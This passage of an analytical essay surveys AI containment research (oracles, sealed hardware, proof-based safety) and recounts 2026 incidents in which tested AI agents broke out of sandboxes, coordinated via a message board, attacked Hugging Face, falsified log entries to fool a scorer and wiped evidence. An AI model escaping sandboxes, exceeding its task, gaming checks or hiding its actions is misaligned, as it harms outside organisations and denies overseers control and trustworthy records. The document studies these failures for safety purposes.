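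This is a useful definition of containment, since an AI can leak information without including it in an answer. But a universal checker is probably still impossible under this definition. Alfonseca and colleagues' main proof doesn't use Rice's theorem, and a similar argument seems to work against Fox's definition. A machine could run any computation in a form that reveals no secrets, then publish a secret if the computation finishes. To decide whether this machine is contained, the checker would have to decide whether the computation stops. Fox could avoid this by counting almost any long computation as a leak, but then hardly any useful machine would be contained. Fox also proves that some syntactic properties are undecidable, and leaves open whether containment is one of them.

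### The wider case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that the field of AI safety has assumed, without proof, that advanced AI can be controlled. Computer scientists usually check whether a problem is known to be unsolvable before spending resources on it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that partial safety isn't enough when human existence is at stake.

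Part of the argument is about what control means. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four ways the car could respond.

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
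| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could benefit from a workout |

Giving the car more freedom to interpret the order reduces the harm a badly worded order can do, but it also reduces the passenger's control. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people sometimes give foolish or malicious orders, and if an AI can overrule them, people are not in control.

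The trade-off is real, but most passengers would be happy with a car that stopped at the first safe place. Such a car fails Yampolskiy's test only because the test requires perfection. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-ten chance both fall short of 100% safety, but the difference between them matters enormously. An argument that the risk can't be zero doesn't help anyone tell which they face.

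The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the failure to solve alignment so far is not very strong evidence that nobody can. The demand for proof is more convincing as a rule for developers, because it is reasonable to expect strong evidence of safety from someone who wants to switch on a dangerous machine, even if control later turns out to be possible.

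Yampolskiy also quotes a short proof that concerns people more than computation. Even if one group built a provably safe AI, somebody else could remove its safeguards, or build a different AI without any, and distribute it so widely that nobody could recall it. One safe AI therefore doesn't protect the world from all the others. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't show that the first group would lose control of its own AI.

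Other writers have drawn similar conclusions from various theorems. Sawsan Haider argues that complete control is unattainable because of five constraints: incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, which is much more than containment requires.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a clearer mistake when it claims that the halting problem shows computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". CSER's program that prints one sentence is a counterexample. Computers can predict the outcomes of many algorithms, but not all.

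Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, 2026) also use Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that perfect alignment and full control are impossible for sufficiently general AI. They propose relying on varied AI agents to keep one another in check. To test the idea, they ran ten debates about ethical questions and analysed 1,029 comments. In some debates a human tried to change the opinions of proprietary models, and in others two open models tried to change the opinions of the other open models. The open models changed their opinions much more often.

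Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this diversity as a source of resilience. It could equally be a weakness, since an AI whose opinions are easy to change would make a poor guard against other AIs. The agents only debated, so the experiment didn't test whether one AI would stop another from doing harm.

### Prevention without prediction

HaltHarm can be contained without predicting what it will do. It is dangerous only because it has a way to hurt people once T has finished. If its computer has no connection to anything that could hurt anyone, the program can find a contradiction in set theory without harming anyone.

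Somebody still has to check the barrier, but its designers can choose a design they know how to verify. The halting problem is therefore a very weak objection to physical isolation.

The proof matters more when people want to use what the AI produces. Suppose a sealed AI designs a vaccine factory. The design can't do anything by itself, but if people build the factory, its effects depend on chemistry, the workers and whatever the AI may have hidden in the plans. The keepers could refuse any design they can't prove safe, or ask for a simpler one. If the AI then says no simpler design would work, they have to decide whether to believe it.

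## Sealed machines and question-answering AIs

Before engineers switch an AI on, they can restrict what its computer connects to and what the AI may say. The best designs of this kind are more convincing than the locked house in Vinge's analogy, but each relies on assumptions about the hardware, the people guarding it or the AI's goals.

### A container for testing

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues expected the first AGI to be a research system with bugs. They thought it might even surprise its developers, if a team working on a narrower program ran it without the precautions a human-level AI would need. A container is a layer of software that keeps certain things true whatever the AI does, and it is meant to let developers test such a system safely. The 2016 paper sets six requirements for it.

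- The AI can exchange information only through channels that its developers intended.
- Log files and debugging tools show what the AI really computed.
- The AI can't remove its tripwires or study them in detail.
- Developers can repeat a run exactly, so that they can investigate odd behaviour.
- After a test, they can restore the hardware to its original state, with nothing left behind.
- Experiments that share hardware can't pass information to one another.

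Disconnecting the computer from the internet helps meet the first requirement but does little for the others. The computer may also not stay disconnected, because developers sometimes reconnect a machine to get around a technical problem.

A follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), quotes Vinge's view that confinement is impractical and agrees that containment is "not a long-term solution". It recommends containment for the period when developers are trying to give an AI safer properties. One is value learning, in which the AI learns what people value and then promotes it. Another is corrigibility, meaning the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist their attempts. An AI with both properties wouldn't need a container, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first try, and without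 a container they might not be able to try again.

This is much easier than holding a superintelligence forever. The container only has to work for the length of a test, on an AI that may not be far ahead of its makers. But the makers won't know how intelligent the AI is until they have tested it, so they need a wide margin of safety. Existing software didn't offer one. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had contained critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested there were many more. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that a human could easily find, but saw no reason to believe this would stop a smarter-than-human AI. In 2026, AI agents that were not superintelligent got out of company sandboxes.

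They propose combining several different kinds of barrier, with alarms between them. If an AI had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three barriers, and the chances were independent, its chance of getting through all three would be one in a thousand. The real chance would be higher, because an AI that is good at finding flaws in one barrier is probably good at finding them in the others. The alarms partly make up for this, because an AI that passes the first barrier but sets off an alarm at the second loses its progress when the developers shut it down and reset the machine.

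Developers can also keep information from the AI. They control everything a confined AI learns from, so secrecy protects them better than it usually does in computer security, where attackers can find things out elsewhere. They could leave out the manuals for the AI's own software, books on salesmanship and personal details about the staff. Withholding information conflicts with value learning, since an AI that studies what people want also learns how to manipulate them. Developers who train a model on most of the public internet have already given up most of this protection.

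Babcock and colleagues worry about containers that are too strict as well as too weak. If the container makes ordinary work impossible, a researcher will eventually disable an essential part of it to get something done. They expect responsible teams to accept moderate inconvenience and expense, such as erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs, or paying for extra supervisors who practise with drills.

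They wanted this work to start long before anyone needed it, and cited Schneier's law: "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." It takes years of independent review to find out whether others can break it. A superintelligence would test a container better than any reviewer could, so even one that had passed every review would be unproven against a superintelligence.

### Guillotine

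*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) probably contains the most detailed design for a sealed machine. The AI and the software that supervises it run on separate processors. The AI's processors have no wiring to the supervisor's memory, so this part of the isolation doesn't depend on software correctly refusing a request. The AI communicates with the outside world only through the supervisor, which can pause and inspect the AI.

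If that fails, there are physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants. The machine has six levels of isolation. At the lowest, the AI works normally under supervision. At higher levels, the machine disconnects its own power and network cables, then damages them so that someone has to replace them by hand, and finally destroys the data centre by fire, flood or other means. If the supervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the machine goes offline automatically.

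Five of the seven administrators must agree to give the AI more freedom, but any three can restrict it further. The AI would therefore have to win over five of them to gain more freedom. It would also need five to prevent a shutdown, because three loyal administrators could order one. The drawback is that three mistaken administrators can shut down a useful system.

Guillotine is a proposal, and its fail-safes work only if a person or a detector notices that the AI is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues leave the detector for others to design. At the lowest level of isolation, people receive all of the AI's output, so Guillotine does little to protect them from bad advice. Because Guillotine would make AI more expensive to run, the team wants governments to require it for dangerous models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that use it properly.

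### Oracles

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Five years later, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described two oracle designs that they argued would be both safe and useful. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the AI: that it could be arbitrarily intelligent, that it would prefer escaping to anything else, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release. Their one generous assumption was that it could not escape its box any other way. An oracle that could say anything would therefore give the answer that freed it. To prevent this, its keepers could either make that answer unavailable or remove the oracle's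 reason for giving it.

### A short list of answers

The "low-bandwidth oracle" makes the dangerous answer unavailable. Its keepers write a list of acceptable answers in advance, and the oracle picks one. In one example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle gets a reward of

R = (N − r) / (N − 1),

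where N is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 101 companies, the tenth best earns 0.91.

The method can also handle questions without an obvious right answer. If the keepers want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. They then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have turned out.

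The keepers can measure in bits how much an oracle can tell them. One bit is the most information a yes-or-no answer can carry. Each further answer doubles the number of possible messages, so twenty answers can select one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, messages. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of a question-and-answer game for language models, proves the general rule. If a questioner asks T questions and each has A possible answers, the replies carry at most T × log₂ A bits about whatever the questioner is trying to find out, even when each question depends on the earlier replies.

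| What the oracle may send | Maximum bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| One choice from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 33 yes-or-no answers | 33 | 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive |
| A page of 3,000 letters and spaces | About 14,300 | About 10⁴²⁹⁴ |

Most possible pages are gibberish, but even if English is so predictable that each character adds only one bit, there are about 10⁹⁰³ pages to choose from. Twenty bits is only about enough for a four-letter word, and it is hard to persuade a guard with so little text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, the AI lost most of its advantage over expert persuaders when it had to write less.

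The limit applies to the combined total of what the keepers read, so small answers add up. An oracle that gives 20 yes-or-no answers a day can send 3,000 bits in 150 days, or a page of English at one bit per character. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

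Using several oracles creates the same problem. In one example, the keepers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but the two halves might form a dangerous message that gets both oracles released. The keepers can avoid this if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second, but many questions can't be divided this way.

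People can impose a similar limit on the AI agents companies use today. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a fixed program that stands between a language model and the outside world and converts whatever the model writes into one of a limited set of messages. The conversion can't add information, so the size of the set limits how much the model can leak in each message, even if someone has tricked it into trying.

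Limiting how many bits an AI can output restricts how precisely it can steer people, but not how bad the worst available answer is. If the question is whether to launch a missile, one bit is enough for a catastrophe. The low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if every answer on its list is safe, so someone has to check them all. At a minute per answer, checking a list of 1,048,576 would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

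A 20-bit answer is more useful when people have already narrowed down the options. If chemists had a list of a million promising drugs, an oracle could save many lives by picking the best one. But it couldn't explain its choice, suggest a drug that wasn't on the list or design a factory to make the drug. A short list of allowed answers is therefore most restrictive for questions where people have no idea what the answer might be, which are the ones they would most want a superintelligence to answer.

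### An answer that nobody reads

An oracle can also influence events by making predictions. If it announces that a company's shares will rise, investors may buy them and push up the price. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for correct predictions may word its predictions to make them come true. Shortening the list of possible answers doesn't remove this incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

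Their "counterfactual oracle" is meant to remove the incentive. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it. Usually, the keepers switch it off with no reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

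R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest, on average, when the oracle gives its honest expectation. One such score is −(F − o)². If a price is equally likely to end up at 0 or 10, an answer of 5 scores −25, while an answer of 0 or 10 scores −50 on average.

This oracle gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. Its best policy is always to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it.

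Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its answers, but its predictions remained inaccurate when people did.

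That inaccuracy is a tradeoff of the design. An oracle rewarded for being right after its forecast is published would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be perfect, but only because publishing it had changed the outcome. If its forecasts had a bigger effect on investors, such an oracle could have a great deal of power over the economy without ever being wrong.

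For warnings, people need the counterfactual answer. If they ask whether a bank will fail, they want to know what will happen if nobody hears the warning, so that they can prevent the failure.

The design only works for certain questions, because the automatic system has to find out the truth after an erasure. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people will really test the treatment when the answer is erased. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The scoring system has to be secure, because an oracle that could tamper with its score would have something to gain even if no one read its answer.

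Later designs are meant to get the same result without hiding real answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes part of a system called Scientist AI, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its estimates are supposed to depend only on its data and starting assumptions, not on what will happen if people believe them.

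The counterfactual oracle relies on incentives more than confinement, and it works only if the AI wants the reward its designers chose. An oracle that valued freedom for its own sake would still have a reason to manipulate its readers. If the designers have misjudged what the AI wants, a single choice from a short list of safe answers is still safe, but the counterfactual design may give no protection. Using both would make sense, although the keepers would have to accept the restrictions of both.

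### Acting on an answer

Even in a perfect box, an AI affects the world through its answers. Suppose engineers ask an oracle whether a dam will survive the spring floods. The answer is a single bit, yes or no, but thousands of people downstream will stay in their homes if it is yes and leave if it is no.

If the engineers had planned to evacuate the town whatever the oracle said, its answer would have had no influence, but there would also have been little point in asking. Advice is useful for making a decision only if it might change the decision. An oracle's influence is therefore what its keepers want from it, not a leak that better engineering could stop. An AI with no influence on anyone would be perfectly contained, but its owners would have no reason to keep it running.

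Still, the keepers can choose which kinds of influence to accept. They can avoid asking about decisions they couldn't reverse. They can also prefer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct, even if the person or machine that found the numbers was dishonest.

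Many valuable questions have answers that are hard to check. Checking a plan to reform an economy might be as hard as writing one, and a drug that passes every trial could have an effect that appears only after 20 years. An oracle limited to answers that people can fully check would be very safe and excellent at mathematics, but much less help with politics or medicine.

### Safety by proof

Mathematical proofs can be extremely hard to find, but a simple program can check them if they are written in enough detail. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes to control AI on this basis. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro helped develop the theory of instrumental convergence. Their central claim is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

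In their scheme, people first write an exact specification, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. An AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A separate checker, which the AI is not allowed to write, verifies the proof, and secure hardware refuses to run any program without a valid one. The checker can be very simple, and one for a widely used proof system takes only 300 lines of code. People don't need to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof, because a valid proof holds even if a malicious AI wrote it.

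Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical devices, so that drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI would act only with a proof that the action was allowed. They doubt that anyone could verify a large neural network directly, so they hope that other AI systems will extract what the network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that comes with a proof. In 2023 they expected AI to become good at proving theorems soon, and it has, but turning everything a large network has learned into verified code is much more ambitious.

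Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof of safety is the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument is reasonable when no proof exists, but it doesn't apply when a proof exists and nobody has found it. A system could be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety were too long to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but reply that its users would have to rely on other evidence, which a clever adversary could fake. Their argument therefore supports the narrower claim that users can't be certain a system is safe without a proof.

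### The machine and the model

Critics of this approach point out that a theorem about a computer applies to a mathematical description of the computer, which the actual machine may not match. They don't think a superintelligence could break the theorem itself.

This has already happened. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a weakness that researchers found in ordinary memory chips. According to the circuit diagram, a program can't change protected memory, but on some chips it can, because the components affect one another in ways the diagram leaves out. Even a proof that covered every transistor would fail in the same way if it assumed that transistors always behave as designed.

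Yampolskiy quotes a broader version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That is possible, but the memory chips are a more immediate worry because existing physics was enough to explain what went wrong with them.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a proof tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. The tool couldn't show that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave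 a failure rate of about 40%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some diseases take years to develop.

Omohundro answered a similar criticism in the comments on *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, a defence of proof-based safety. He wrote that a board of experts would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. He added that nobody had proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. As with the low-bandwidth oracle, people judge the list and the machine is restricted to it. This answers Dickson's point about DNA, but it has the same drawback as the oracle, since the synthesiser can't make a new medicine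 until the board has approved it.

Proof is better suited to sealing a machine than to judging its advice. Engineers can state exactly, and sometimes prove, that a program sends nothing except through a particular channel, but they can't do the same for the claim that its advice will not harm anyone.

*In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* also argues that a model doesn't have to be exact to support a proof. If engineers prove that a device is safe at any temperature below 50 degrees, they only need to know that the temperature stays below 50, not its exact value. Similarly, a cautious model of a memory chip would allow for some interference between its parts, and the designers would have to improve the chip until the proof worked despite that interference.

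Engineers already design bridges with this kind of safety margin. But a margin covers only the problems that designers have allowed for, and a hostile superintelligence, unlike a bridge, would look for the ones they missed. The margin might still be wide enough, but nobody can prove that the list of possible problems is complete.

Defenders of proof-based safety recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if the real world stops matching the model. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal, liked the monitoring but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring helps check whether it is. But the commenter has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a proof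 about a model can establish.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro list the gap between a physical device and its mathematical description as an unsolved problem, and say researchers still need a way to measure and limit the resulting errors. They also want a proof that a device can detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it, but nobody has one. In his later comment, Omohundro wrote that proofs about software are enough if the attacker can use only the digital channels the designers intended, but that proving security against physical attacks also requires a model of the device. An AI confined to a computer is an unusual case because its thinking is a physical process inside the hardware meant to contain it.

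Proving something about only one part of the system avoids some of these difficulties. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a software layer that receives every action an AI agent requests and lets through only those that a written policy allows. A computer has checked the proof that the layer does this for any sequence of requests. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals, and the limits on checking arbitrary programs don't apply because the program being checked is the layer, not the AI. The guarantee doesn't cover faults in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, which other barriers have to deal with.

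Such a layer would be a valuable part of the container Babcock and colleagues had in mind, since it would remove one class of flaws. But it can only enforce the policy people have written. If the policy allows the AI to send emails to customers, the layer will deliver all of them, including one that persuades a customer to do something the AI isn't allowed to do itself.

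## The escapes of AI agents from company sandboxes in 2026

AI companies' everyday sandboxes are much less strict than a design like Guillotine. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. These agents were well short of superintelligence, so the case is evidence about ordinary barriers and present-day AI.

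### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's fullest account of the escapes. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It ran the models' agents on isolated virtual computers. In many of the experiments, it gave them no internet access and no means of contacting one another, but the agents found ways to get both.

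| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the shared service |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service |
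| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and starts closing the gaps it knows about |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
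| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

The cryptographer Matthew Green dates the start a little earlier, writing in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) that agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April. He and OpenAI both date the breakout itself to late May.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report. They concentrated on the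 events of 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of the rest.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July to take a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. One of them set up a new message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The news site The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, in its own analysis, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

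The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems before knowing whose agents they were.

### What the agents were after

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a piece of software in a particular way and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

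OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went there mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right code for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

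The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the code, which meant many agents already had what they needed to pass. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores. The agents behaved much like Babcock and colleagues' imaginary Super Mario player, but less competently, because they attacked another company for no benefit.

The case gives some support to instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access, login details and information that might be useful to the group. Their goal of a higher test score was about as modest as Bostrom's 32 paperclips, and it still gave them a reason to break into other people's computers. But the evidence doesn't suggest that the agents wanted power for anything beyond the test. Activity at Hugging Face fell on 12 July, after many agents' runs had ended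 and the break-in had turned up little that would help to trick the scorer. This is closer to Thorstad's view that an agent that seeks some power need not seek all of it.

Self-preservation doesn't explain much of what happened either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. OpenAI thinks this cooperation developed because it had trained agents to work in teams.

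The agents didn't all behave the same way. One read the board, called the activity clearly unethical and refused to take part. Another stopped because its instructions covered the test and not Hugging Face, but it carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Someone on the board suggested politely emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access, and another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in the main phase of the attack.

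Neither report describes an agent asking anyone at OpenAI to let it out, so no one really had the role of the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment. The only guards the agents persuaded were other agents. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an AI can talk its way past a human guard.

Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to keep its log files accurate, and this barrier partly failed. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. In every case they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also did not alter their written reasoning, which investigators relied on heavily to find out what had happened. An AI trying to deceive its developers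 would presumably have been more careful, so these agents are a poor guide to how well it would succeed.

### Five or six weeks

OpenAI could have stopped all this much earlier. An internal team saw the warning signs in late May, but the security team didn't act until 5 July, the day after the crash. If the internal team saw them between 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet, and the end of the month, OpenAI took 35 to 40 days to act and 50 to 55 days to discover that its agents had attacked another company. The Decoder had written that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised this, which was true but a large underestimate.

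On 5 July, the people in charge of the response still didn't know that the agents had a message board. They wiped it by accident when they rebuilt the service. They had apparently treated the crash as a fault in the service rather than a sign of what the agents were doing, and they let the hacking tests resume. Green harshly criticizes this response as a temporary fix that left a known, weeks-old flaw in place.

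The delay weakens one objection to Bostrom's treacherous turn: that a hostile AI would at first hide its aims badly and so warn its developers. The OpenAI agents weren't hiding from people at all, and their developers still missed the warning for more than a month. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the run.

OpenAI already had a tripwire, automated monitors that read the reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. When it later ran them on the records, it found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested adding the software and standing instructions that surround its public ChatGPT models, and found that these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

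OpenAI was running so many agents that even a hundredfold reduction, if it had applied evenly to the 700 that joined the attack, would have left about seven. One agent was enough to start the message board.

OpenAI stopped the test runs on 19 July. It then shut down and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and paused some of its training. It now requires the monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, can use tools during training or testing. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 150 actions in that time. OpenAI eventually wants a system that shuts down serious cases without waiting for a person.

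### Anthropic, Google and the months after

Other organisations soon reported incidents of their own. According to Furze's *Rogue AI*, three of the world's largest AI companies admitted within a fortnight that their models had broken into somebody else's systems.

Claude models compromised three outside organisations during hacking tests at Anthropic. The security company ReversingLabs quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude used basic methods and worked only on the task it had been set. The models had internet access and assumed that any system they could reach was part of the exercise. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) therefore classes this as a badly configured test and the OpenAI case as a real failure of containment. The distinction is a good one, because a model that uses access it was given hasn't shown that the sandbox is weak, although the people outside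 may not care about the difference.

Google's case seems to have been milder. Green mentions it in one joking sentence, saying that the company "coaxed" its Gemini model into attacking some websites.

According to Fortune (2026), during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The institute called this "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". Wiping the evidence was a more worrying kind of concealment than the false entries at OpenAI, because people would have needed that evidence to find out what the agents had done.

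More details about OpenAI came out in September. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention agents that used an old wiki site to communicate and others that attacked a public software repository. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, adds that OpenAI's agents got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments, after failing at their assigned tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an extensive review of the agents' internet use was ongoing.

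Late that month OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had found a way to contact a chatbot outside the company. This was a much firmer response than anything OpenAI did in late May. Agents were still getting past the company's restrictions about two months after it learned of the Hugging Face incident.

### Breaking out without escaping

News reports called all these events escapes. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that people tend to confuse, and illustrates them with the Hugging Face attack.

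- *Breaking in* is getting into a system without permission, as human hackers do every day.
- *Breaking out* is getting past the limits that a developer has placed on an AI.
- *Full escape* leaves the AI running where its developer can no longer shut it down.
- *Insider infiltration* involves an AI working against an organisation from a trusted position inside it.

When Sourbut wrote in October, AI had already broken into and out of computer systems. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though he thought they might be close. Accounts of the incidents from late November and early December describe neither.

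In Anthropic's tests, Claude broke into other systems without breaking out of its sandbox. The OpenAI agents did both, and gained a foothold on another company's cloud service. But they were still running on OpenAI's computers. When a run ended, its agent stopped, and every central coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified had stopped by the morning of 12 July. To escape fully, the agents would have had to copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, and find computers powerful enough to run them. OpenAI doesn't report that they did so. It has since tightened access to its weights, which is sensible, since the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

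The incident was therefore a breakout in the strict sense, and OpenAI could recover from it by stopping the runs. The events provide little evidence about what would happen if an AI were already beyond its developer's reach.

The supervisors of the AI in *Universal Paperclips* give it everything it needs, which makes it a better example of insider infiltration. Stronger sandboxes wouldn't help against such an AI, because its owners would already have let it out.

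### Would better sandboxes have held?

Many commentators blame the companies, not the AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give agents powerful hacking tools and let them run unwatched for days. Newport adds that companies could build other kinds of AI, such as the systems behind self-driving cars, which choose plans by more predictable methods. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that calling the agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the important issues. Higgins argues that the word excuses the companies, and that nobody appears to have restricted the agents from hacking outside servers.

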